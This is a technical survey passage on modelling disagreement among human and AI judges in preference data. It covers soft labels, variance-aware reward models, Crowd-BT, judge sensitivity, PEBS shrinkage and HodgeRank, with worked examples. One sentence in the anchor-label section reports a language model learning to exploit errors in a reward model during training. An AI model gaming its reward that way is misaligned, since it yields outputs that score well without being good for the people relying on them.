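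Recording which judge gave each label takes almost no extra work, but each judge has to label enough related pairs. Having judges return after a delay to label the same pairs again requires more labels, but it doesn't require a theory of how tastes on different pairs are related. Without these repeats, any taste that the model fails to describe is counted as noise, so the model usually underestimates individual preference.

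The part of a judge's preference that carries over to new responses is arguably more useful for personalisation, since a system has to predict what someone will think of responses nobody has seen yet. The best design is probably to record which judge gave each label and to ask the same judges a few hundred of the questions again. The repeated answers can be used to estimate the total stable disagreement between judges, and subtracting the model's estimate from that total gives the amount the model misses.

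### What vote shares recover

Many preference datasets have only a few votes per pair, with no repeat judgments and no usable record of who cast each vote. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The study set aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

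The researchers conclude that most of this disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotation errors. They read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair. They cited response length in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and a factual or other error in a response in 14% and 24%. This is good evidence that the annotators had something to disagree about, but weaker evidence that their disagreement was stable, since an annotator who hardly cares about length might choose the long response today and the short one tomorrow. The votes on each pair came from different people, so they can't show whether any one annotator would make the same choice again.

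What the votes do estimate is the share of the population that would choose A. A soft label is this share, used as a training target in place of the majority's choice. For a pair on which A wins seven votes out of ten, training maximises

0.7 × log P(A over B) + 0.3 × log P(B over A).

With ten votes, the soft-label log-likelihood equals the average of log P(chosen over rejected) over the separate votes, so a soft label holds the same information as the anonymous votes behind it. Soft labels improve on majority labels, which erase the difference between 7–3 and 10–0. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that Bradley–Terry models trained on soft labels assign smaller gaps than those trained on majority labels, as expected.

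With few judges, the observed share of votes for A is only a rough estimate of the true share. If the true share is 0.7, four judges will all vote for A 24% of the time and split evenly 26% of the time.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to get more information from each annotator by asking how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. They averaged three annotators' guesses, and the average can only be as good as the annotators' knowledge of other people's tastes. Re-annotating the training data would have been too expensive, so they sampled ten votes per pair from a language model and required a larger reward gap when those votes agreed. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and the annotators' guesses rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer. The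 test set had only 150 pairs, so the improvement is suggestive at best.

Sampling one model ten times also uses the model's own inconsistency, which is variation within a judge, as a stand-in for disagreement between people. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this substitution. It studies autoraters, language models that judge responses automatically, with the aim of having them output the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer response B. Asking an untrained Gemma-2-9B the same question 30 times and taking the fraction of its answers for B gave a mean squared error of 0.122 against the annotators' vote share. Having the model reason and then state a probability once gave a smaller error, 0.107.

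They then trained autoraters to predict the share. One of their methods needs only one vote per pair and penalises the squared difference between the predicted probability and the vote. When 70% of the population would vote for B, a prediction of 0.7 minimises the expected penalty, so single votes on many different pairs are enough to learn the shares.

The expected penalty at that best prediction is still 0.21, the variance of the vote, and no amount of training can reduce it without the judges' identities. A predictor given the judge's identity could reduce it to the average variance within judges, which is 0.09 in the mixed panel and 0 in the divided one.

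Li and colleagues compared two ways of allocating 50,000 votes. For Gemma-2-9B, reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each gave an error of 0.076, and supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each gave 0.097. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence by one constant gave 0.084. The first two results differ in training method as well as data, so they don't isolate the effect of the allocation. All the votes came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was told to adopt a randomly chosen persona each time, so the target mixes differences between personas with Gemini's own randomness in unknown proportions.

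If the result holds for people, the most efficient way to learn vote shares is to collect one anonymous vote on each of many pairs. However, such data cannot be used to separate individual preference from noise.

A set of reward models can also match the vote shares. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) trains such a set so that the fraction of models preferring A equals the fraction of annotators who do. Sets of two to four models fitted the votes better than any single model could, and the improvement levelled off at around six. The models need not represent groups of like-minded people. Ten models, seven of which prefer A, would fit the uniform panel perfectly, although that panel contains no groups.

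### Reward models with a mean and a variance

Another approach represents disagreement within one reward model by giving each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single value. It goes back to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). In the version that later work has built on most, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and

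P(A over B) = Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0, A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 70% of the time when both are 1.35. Training works as it does for Bradley–Terry.

The standard deviation is meant to capture what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects a judge's choice but is not an input to the reward model, including both the annotator's identity and random errors of judgment. A high σ therefore marks a response as contested without showing why, since a 70/30 vote leads to the same σ whether the judges share a preference and sometimes err or have different preferences.

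They tested the method on Anthropic's HH dataset, where annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Their measure of hidden context is

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²),

which falls as hidden context accounts for more of the variation in utility. Models trained on one kind of judgment had an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. Training on both together, without recording which instruction applied, lowered it to 0.53. The method had picked up a real source of conflict in the labels with no information about the instructions.

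The levels are less reliable than the drop. A second version of the method, which replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a fixed set of utility values, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three datasets. The 0.89 is therefore not good evidence that 11% of the variation in helpfulness is individual taste.

Knowing which responses are contested is useful even when the cause is unknown. The researchers scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises a high σ. They tested this score on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The percentile score reduced this to 20% with the normal distribution and 13% with the fixed utility values, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by only about two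 percentage points.

### Why comparisons do not determine the variance

Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities in this model unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. Fang and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry has only the problem with the added constant, because it fixes the size of the noise in advance.

Votes on a single pair determine even less. A 70/30 vote requires only that the gap between the means be 0.52 times the combined standard deviation, which is the square root in the formula. A gap of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits the vote, and so does a gap of 5.2 with a combined standard deviation of 10. The spread could belong to A, to B or to both.

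Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own shift and scale without affecting any probability. Separate shifts would change r², however, because they add to the variance of μ. A trained model outputs definite variances only because the same network is used for all prompts, so the values depend on how that network generalises as well as on the votes.

It helps to collect graded choices, as MultiPref did by letting annotators report a tie, a slight preference or a clear one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a mean-and-variance model in which a difference in utility below 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear preference. Because the two cut-offs are fixed, the frequencies of the grades determine both the difference in mean utility and the combined standard deviation. They don't show how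 much of the spread comes from each response. The method also relies on the assumption that all annotators draw the line between slight and clear in the same place.

To test how well each model detects disputed pairs, the researchers measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen disputed pair as more contested than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing would score 0.5. Their model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while Bradley–Terry models trained on all the votes scored 0.438 and 0.489. Their model also predicted individual votes slightly better. It does detect disputed pairs, but only weakly, and the test does not show whether the annotators would have disagreed again if they had labeled the same pairs a second time.

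### Two anchor labels per response

Fang and colleagues remove the remaining freedom by adding labels for single responses. An anchor label records whether the utility of a response exceeds a fixed threshold τ, which under the normal model happens with probability

q = Φ([μ − τ] / σ).

One threshold gives one equation for two unknowns, and a second threshold completes the system. Write z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals the two probabilities. Then

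σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

For example, set the thresholds at −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments place a response above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the upper one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. If the labels are bad, normal and good, a response has a larger spread when more judges call it either bad or good.

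The theory guarantees recovery of the mean and variance only if the model is right and the anchor labels come from the same distribution of utilities as the votes. In a simulation that met these conditions, the anchored model recovered both. It clearly outperformed the plain mean-and-variance model even when the researchers randomly altered 40% of the anchor labels.

For real preference data, Llama models were trained on vote shares, and the anchor labels came from other AI models. One source was Skywork, an existing reward model. The others were two versions of DeepSeek-V4, which scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities such as correctness and clarity. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The table shows the accuracy of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses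 a higher score.

| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry | Mean and variance | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek Pro anchors | DeepSeek Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

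Anchors helped most where the other models did badly, and made almost no difference to the larger model trained on HelpSteer2. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the best anchored version of the larger model beat the plain mean-and-variance model by 0.4 points after training on MultiPref and by 1.4 points after training on HelpSteer2.

Some of the improvement may come from extra information about quality and have little to do with the variance. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, and none of the models without anchors had access to its judgments. A Bradley–Terry model given the same information would have been a useful control. Copying can't explain all of the improvement, though, because DeepSeek Flash scores 81.7% by itself and the larger models trained with its anchors scored higher.

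The anchored models also worked better for training a language model. With the plain mean-and-variance model, quality soon fell as the language model learned to exploit errors in the reward, while training with the anchored models remained stable. Another reward model measured the quality, so this result is also about agreement between AI models.

None of these tests checks whether σ matches disagreement among people. In the theory, an anchor label is one judge's opinion, drawn at random from the same population as the votes, but in the experiments a single AI model scored each response, with its randomness turned off for DeepSeek. Those labels contain no disagreement between judges, so the spread they help determine partly measures how hard it is to predict one model's score from the text.

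Human judges could supply the anchor labels instead, and σ would then describe the spread of human opinion about a response. But if each judge labelled each response once and anonymously, that spread would combine individual preference with noise. A judge who would call a response good today and normal next week widens the spread as much as two judges who firmly disagree.

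## Correcting for rating habits and for reliability

The simplest judge-specific models assume that all judges share one ranking and differ only in how they report it. These models set every departure d(k, i) in the basic equation to zero and keep the terms for the judge's rating habit or sensitivity. That leaves only one or two extra numbers to estimate per judge, which is feasible with a few dozen labels from each. But a judge with unusual tastes still gives unusual labels, and in these models those labels can be represented only as an odd rating habit or as unreliability.

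### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. They described each observer by a set of error rates, which give the probability of recording each possible label for each possible true answer. They knew neither the error rates nor the true answers, so they alternated between working out the probable answers from the estimated error rates and re-estimating the error rates by comparing each observer's labels with those answers.

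Their procedure (expectation–maximisation, or EM) can start from a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. The analyst compares each judge's labels with the guess to estimate the error rates, then uses those rates to compute how probable each answer is for each item. These probabilities replace the guess, and the cycle repeats until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose three judges label responses as acceptable or unacceptable. Half the responses are acceptable, and the judges are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. If the first judge accepts a response and the other two reject it, the odds that it is acceptable are

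(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 2.6,

which is a probability of 72%. A majority vote would have rejected it.

We can work out the judges' accuracies from how often they agree. We define e as twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so e is 0 for a coin flipper and 1 for a perfect judge. If two judges make independent mistakes, and each is equally accurate on both kinds of response, then twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their e values. In the example, the first judge agrees with the second 66% of the time and with the third 58% of the time, while the second and third agree 54% of the time. The products are therefore 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, and the first judge's e is √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%.

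The square root could also be −0.8. Judges who were right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often, and every inferred answer would be reversed. To choose between the two solutions, the analyst has to assume that the judges mostly do better than chance.

It is doubtful that AI judges on a panel make mistakes independently. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the Dawid–Skene method for panels in which each rater is a language model or a different prompt. Suppose the second and third judges are really one model under two names, with an accuracy of 70%. They always agree with each other and agree with the first judge 66% of the time. The same calculation now estimates an accuracy of 100% for the two copies and 66% for the first judge, which is actually the best of the three. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge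 via Ising Models* (2026) treats Dawid–Skene as a special case and also fits models in which judges' votes can depend on each other.

### Reliability in comparisons

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought this idea to comparisons with a model they named Crowd-BT. It gives each judge k a reliability q, the probability of reporting the true preference between two items. Then

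P(k reports i over j) = q × P(i over j) + (1 − q) × P(j over i),

where the probabilities on the right come from the Bradley–Terry model with one set of utilities for everybody.

When q is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When q is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever the utilities are, so the judge's votes have no effect on the ranking. Chen and colleagues call such a judge a spammer. When q is 0, the judge reports the reverse of the true preference, perhaps out of malice or because they misunderstood the instructions, and the model counts each vote for i as a vote for j.

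To fit the model, Chen and colleagues start with every q at 1 and estimate the utilities. They then alternate between estimating each judge's q with the utilities fixed and re-estimating the utilities with the q values fixed. They also add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, with a perfect judge deciding. Without it, a real item that had won all its comparisons would have no finite best estimate, because raising its utility would always improve the fit.

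The starting point matters because Crowd-BT also has a mirror-image solution: reversing all the utilities and replacing every q by 1 − q leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues tested this with simulated judges who made 4,000 comparisons among 100 items. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order. For the last column, they set each judge's starting q from that judge's answers on five pairs whose correct order was known.

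| Average reliability of judges | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all starting at 1 | Crowd-BT, five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

When most judges were bad, Crowd-BT without the pairs with known answers produced a nearly reversed ranking, ordering only 10.9% of pairs correctly. A few known answers were enough to fix this.

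On real data the improvement was smaller. Chen and colleagues had 624 online workers compare passages from 491 documents and choose the one that was harder to read. Experts had already assigned each document a reading level. Bradley–Terry put 68.2% of document pairs in the experts' order, and Crowd-BT put 69.8%. The workers were already fairly good, so there was little to correct. They also made only about 20 comparisons each, which is too few to measure reliability well. For a judge with a true q of 0.8, the standard error would be at least 0.09.

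### One sensitivity per judge

Crowd-BT assumes that an unreliable judge makes mistakes even when the choice is obvious. That fits someone who clicks without reading. It fits less well for a judge who can tell a good answer from a terrible one but not from a slightly worse one. For this kind of judge, the sensitivity s(k) from the basic equation is more natural:

log-odds of choosing i over j = s(k) × [c(i) − c(j)].

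The two models can agree on pairs of moderate difficulty and differ on easy ones, as these probabilities of choosing the better item show.

| Consensus gap | Crowd-BT, reliability 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the sensitivity model to rank chatbots from the votes of AI judges. They argue that language models seldom give deliberately wrong answers but differ in how well they distinguish responses of similar quality.

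Doubling every sensitivity and halving every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the sensitivities to have a geometric mean of 1. They also require them to be positive, which rules out the mirror-image solution. The model can then be fitted in a loop:

1. Set every sensitivity to 1 and fit the consensus utilities to all the votes. This is the pooled model.
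2. Hold the utilities fixed. For each judge, run a logistic regression of the judge's votes on the consensus gaps, with no intercept. The coefficient is the judge's sensitivity. For instance, a judge who picks the better item 73% of the time when the gap is 2 has a sensitivity of log(0.73 / 0.27) / 2 = 0.5.
3. Rescale the sensitivities to a geometric mean of 1, and adjust the utilities to match.
4. Hold the sensitivities fixed and refit the utilities.
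5. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

(Xu and colleagues adjust the utilities and sensitivities together in small steps, but they maximise the same likelihood.)

The likelihood determines the judges' weights, so nobody has to choose them. When two items are nearly tied, the information in a vote is proportional to the square of the judge's sensitivity. One vote from a judge with a sensitivity of 2 therefore carries as much information as four votes from a judge with a sensitivity of 1. By contrast, *Who can we trust?* (2026) shows that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the probabilities reported by several AI judges is the same as fitting it to their average, so a noisy judge counts as much as a reliable one.

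If all the judges see every pair equally often, a pooled model that ignores sensitivity will still rank the items correctly given enough votes, because an item with a higher utility wins more often with every judge. But it will get the sizes of the gaps between utilities wrong. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the pooled model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true utilities less and less often as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around biased values. The coverage of the judge-aware model's intervals stayed close to 95%. The pooled model's ranking can also be less accurate when data are scarce or when different judges see different pairs.

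Xu and colleagues also applied the judge-aware model to 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of responses, using 10 AI judges. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9955 with a ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 for the pooled model. Three swaps between neighbouring chatbots would produce the first figure. The judge-aware model also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which matched general opinion at the time. But GPT-4 barely led Claude-v1, with a utility of 0.728 against 0.725 and confidence intervals of about 0.2 on either side.

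They also report that the judge-aware intervals on these data were 5.4% narrower on average. This is weak evidence of greater precision, because the two models put the utilities on different scales. The judge-aware utilities range over 1.31 units and the pooled ones over 1.93, so the judge-aware intervals are about 40% wider relative to the range. The judge-aware intervals may still represent the uncertainty more accurately, since the pooled intervals were too narrow in the simulations.

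In another experiment, Xu and colleagues mixed two judges they considered good with six they considered worse. The estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.046 to 3.511, and the two good judges had the highest. The third-highest judge, from the worse group, had an estimate of 2.844, just below the 2.914 of the second good judge. Both good judges came from the same developer, Moonshot AI, so they may have shared some errors. Shared errors can make judges seem more sensitive than they are, as in the example of the model under two names. Xu and colleagues assume independent errors and leave this problem to future work.

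### How a minority taste comes to look unreliable

Reliability and sensitivity both measure agreement with the estimated consensus. Xu and colleagues warn that the sensitivities they estimate are relative to the ranking the model learned and do not measure correctness. A judge can have a low sensitivity because of careless work or different taste.

Suppose ten judges compare pairs of answers, where half the pairs differ in correctness and half in length. All ten prefer a correct answer by a gap of 2. Nine prefer a longer answer by 2, and the tenth prefers a shorter one by 2 but is as consistent as the others. The table also includes someone who flips a coin for every choice.

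| | Each of the nine | Tenth judge | Coin flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the correct answer | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Chooses the longer answer | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Agrees with the consensus overall | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Repeats an earlier choice when asked again | 79% | 79% | 50% |
| Estimated reliability q | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimated sensitivity, relative to the nine | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both models give the tenth judge the same score as the coin flipper and discard all of that judge's votes, including the sound ones about correctness. The panel's average preference for length is (9 × 2 − 2) / 10 = 1.6, but without the tenth judge's votes, the models estimate the consensus preference as 2. Asking the judges some questions again would distinguish the tenth judge from the coin flipper, but neither model uses repeated answers.

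The effect can be much larger when the panel is more evenly split. Suppose the pairs differ only in length, and 60% of the judges prefer longer answers by 2 while 40% prefer shorter ones by 2, so the average gap is 0.4 in favour of longer answers. Crowd-BT's loop starts from a pooled gap of about 0.3 in the same direction. The majority look perfectly reliable against that ranking and the minority perfectly wrong, so their reliabilities go to 1 and 0. The model then reverses the minority's votes, and its next estimate of the gap is 2, as if every judge preferred longer answers.

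Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, make the same objection to Crowd-BT and similar methods, that differences between judges depend on personal preferences for particular items and are not random. They add that these preferences can distort the estimated consensus when each item has only a few labels. If an item's only two judges share an unusual taste, these methods cannot correct for it.

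The minority may also be right. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give the example of a coding expert and two generalists who compare a correct but terse program with a polished one that has a fatal bug. The expert usually prefers the correct program and the generalists the polished one. Pooled across the three, the correct program wins only about 31% of the time. More votes would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain, if the goal is to find code that works. A single positive sensitivity per judge doesn't help, because it gives all three judges the same ranking. (Yu and colleagues allow negative sensitivities in their own model, as well as departures on particular items.)

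Reliability models are therefore safest where a correct answer exists and most judges can recognise it, as with the reading levels, and much riskier for questions of taste. Before discarding a low-scoring judge's votes, an analyst can check whether the judge's disagreements are concentrated on one kind of pair. In the example, the tenth judge disagrees mostly about length, while the coin flipper disagrees equally often on every kind of pair.

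### Slopes, offsets and shrinkage

For ratings, the corresponding correction gives each judge a slope and an offset. PEBS, which Raj presented in a single-author workshop paper, takes the scores of one shared reward model and fits

rating = slope × reward score + offset + noise

separately for each judge.

With few ratings, the fitted slope and offset depend heavily on chance. Using the population's values for everyone avoids this problem but ignores the judges' real differences. Shrinkage takes a weighted average of the two:

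estimate = w × judge's own value + (1 − w) × population value, with w = t / (t + V).

Here t is the variance of the true values across judges, and V is the sampling variance of the judge's own estimate. The weight w is close to 1 when judges differ a lot and the judge has given many ratings.

Suppose t is 4, V is 12, the judge's own slope is 10 and the population slope is 6. Then w is 4 / 16 = 0.25, and the estimate is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. With four times as many ratings, V falls to 3 and w rises to 4 / 7 = 0.57. If the judge's own slope is still 10, the estimate is now 8.3.

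This weight minimises the expected squared error, w²V + (1 − w)²t. The first term comes from chance in the judge's ratings, and the second from treating the judge as more typical than he or she is.

| | Judge's own slope | Population slope | Shrunk slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error, V = 12 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Expected squared error, V = 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.7 |

On average, shrinkage does better than either alternative in both cases. But if a judge's true slope is 10, pulling the estimate down to 7 would make it less accurate.

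The analyst also has to estimate t and V. V is calculated from the scatter of the judge's ratings around the fitted line, the number of ratings, and how much the reward scores vary. To estimate t, Raj subtracts the average V from the variance of the fitted slopes across judges, since some of the spread in those slopes is due to chance. If the result is negative, he sets t to zero, and every judge gets the population slope. He repeats these steps separately for the offsets.

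### PEBS on PRISM

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants. The reward model was a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on the participants' pooled preferences. The error below is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual ratings on PRISM's 100-point scale, for ratings Raj held out when fitting the slopes and offsets.

| Calibration | Error |
|---|---|
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
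| Separate fit for each judge | 23.73 |
| Separate fits with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% compared with the shared calibration. Most of that improvement came from correcting for each judge, since separate fits alone reduced the error by 7.02%. Shrinkage matters more when ratings are scarce. It beat the shared calibration once there were about 5 ratings per judge, whereas separate fits needed about 20 to match it. At around 3 ratings, shrinkage did worse. That shouldn't happen on average with the correct t and V, so the estimates of t and V are probably poor with so little data.

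Most of the gain comes from correcting the offset, which reduced the error by 7.46% on its own, while correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.74%. The offset correction helped even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information, because it mainly uses the fact that some people give higher ratings than others. The offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points between judges, and the noise in a single rating is about 23.5 points. These figures give a judge's own offset a weight of about 0.51 after 5 ratings, 0.68 after 10 and 0.90 after 45.

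Some of this may not be rating habit. A participant who asked difficult questions and got poor answers would look severe unless the reward model recognised the answers as poor. Ratings from the same conversation probably also have something in common. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of random ratings, the improvement fell from 8.58% to 5.88%. In the same test, P-GenRM, a method that groups users by their preferences, achieved 8.13%.

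The results on other data are mixed. On PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful AI responses are, the error fell by 9.66%, although correcting only the slope or only the offset increased the error. On MultiPref, where annotators gave graded preferences, the error fell by only 0.47%. Raj's formula for predicting the improvement was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four sets of ratings, but it predicted 18% for MultiPref.

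PEBS also failed badly with some base models in a test that used rating categories in place of people. The public version of HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five rating categories, such as helpfulness and coherence, as five judges. With reward models trained only on coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium-14B but raised it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The scores from the last two models varied very little, which would make a slope hard to estimate, but Raj does not claim to have shown that this was the cause. The failures are a reason to check the reward model's scores before calibrating them, but they provide little evidence about differences between people. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS helped with all three reward models Raj tried, including a smaller Llama model.

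On PRISM, the predictions became worse for 28.1% of judges. Raj notes that shrinkage is strongest for people with few ratings, and recommends checking its effect on minorities if they are overrepresented in that group.

### Why the predicted choices stay the same

A slope and an offset change the ratings that the model predicts for a judge, but not which response it predicts the judge will prefer. For responses A and B,

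predicted rating of A − predicted rating of B = slope × [reward score of A − reward score of B].

The offset cancels in any comparison, and multiplying by a positive slope cannot change the sign of the difference. If the reward scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, a judge with a slope of 7 and an offset of 50 has predicted ratings of 64 and 57. A judge with a slope of 15 and an offset of 20 has predicted ratings of 50 and 35. Both are predicted to prefer A, as is every other judge with a positive slope.

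Raj proves this and confirms it on PRISM, where accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with both the shared calibration and shrinkage. One of the 1,394 slopes was slightly negative, but it made no difference. The correction improved the log-likelihood of the held-out choices by 5.7%, because the slope changes how confident each prediction is, though the median pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of judges with unusual offsets, but the offset cancels within a pair, so the slopes are a more likely explanation.

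Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained language models on the new labels. He reports that accuracy on held-out people rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. But if the slopes are positive, the uncorrected scores would have produced the same labels as the corrected ones. A comparison with models trained on labels from the uncorrected scores would show whether the shrinkage contributed to the gains.

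Sensitivity models have the same limit. Every judge in such a model is more likely to choose the item with the higher consensus utility, and judges differ only in how likely they are to choose it. The model can improve the estimate of the consensus, but it cannot predict that one person will prefer the secular reply and another the religious one.

With ratings, too, a minority taste can look like a habit. If the tenth judge from the earlier example rated the answers, the ratings would rise with correctness and fall with length. A reward model trained on the whole panel would give higher scores for both. For the tenth judge, the two effects would cancel, and the fitted slope would be about 0, as if this judge hardly distinguished between answers. Shrinkage would then pull the slope up towards the population's, and the model would predict that the judge prefers longer answers. To predict the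 judge's actual preference for shorter answers, the model needs a term that depends on both the judge and the response.

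## A common ranking with individual exceptions

One family of methods, developed between 2008 and 2019, fits a common ranking to as many judges as possible and gives the rest their own scores for the items. It grew out of HodgeRank, which measures how much of a set of comparisons a single ranking can explain.

### HodgeRank

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, start from the margin y(i, j) for each pair of items, which can be the share of votes for i minus the share for j. An 80/20 vote gives a margin of 0.6. HodgeRank then finds the scores s whose differences come closest to the margins, by minimising

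sum over all compared pairs of w(i, j) × [s(i) − s(j) − y(i, j)]²,

where w(i, j) is the number of comparisons between i and j. This is a weighted least-squares problem, which is quick to solve even when many pairs are missing. If the judges compared every pair equally often, an item's score is the sum of its margins against the other items, divided by the number of items. In that case the ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century.

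Suppose A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.4, and A beats C by 0.4. The scores are then 0.33 for A, −0.07 for B, and −0.27 for C.

| Pair | Margin | Explained by the ranking | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C over A | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The remainder is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.2. No set of scores could produce it, because differences between scores add up to zero around a loop. The sums of squares for the two parts add up to the sum for the margins (0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68), so the cycle accounts for 18% of the total. Jiang and colleagues call this share the cyclicity ratio and treat a small remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

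With more items, the remainder splits into local and global cycles. Local cycles appear in triangles, which are sets of three items that judges have compared with each other. Global cycles run around longer loops and leave every triangle consistent. If judges compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and the first item in each pair wins, the data contain a global cycle but no triangles. Global cycles cannot occur once every pair has been compared.

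Jiang and colleagues suggest that when cycles in the preferences are mostly local, the order of neighbouring items is doubtful but the coarse ranking still holds. For example, gourmets' preferences might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all gourmets prefer the second group to the first.

They tried the method on six films from a Netflix dataset, comparing two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. The cyclicity ratio was 0.30 when they counted which film got the higher rating. They judged the order of *Witness* and *October Sky* unreliable because the cyclic part in two triangles was about four times the difference between the films' scores. That difference was about 0.004, so the films were practically tied anyway.

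HodgeRank is still in use. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes it among its methods for ranking language models. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the same split into a Bradley–Terry model, giving every pair a ranking part and a cyclic part.

### Three consistent judges without a common ranking

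Pooled data can contain a cycle even when every judge is consistent. Suppose three judges rank three responses as follows, where + means the judge prefers the first response in the pair.

| Judge's ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | + | + | − |
| B, C, A | − | + | + |
| C, A, B | + | − | + |
| Votes | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 |

In this example of Condorcet's paradox, every margin is 1/3, and each response wins one pair and loses another, so all three scores are 0. The cyclicity ratio is 1, which means the pooled data contain no global ranking. A pooled Bradley–Terry model would give the three responses equal utilities and predict a 50% chance of either response winning in every pair.

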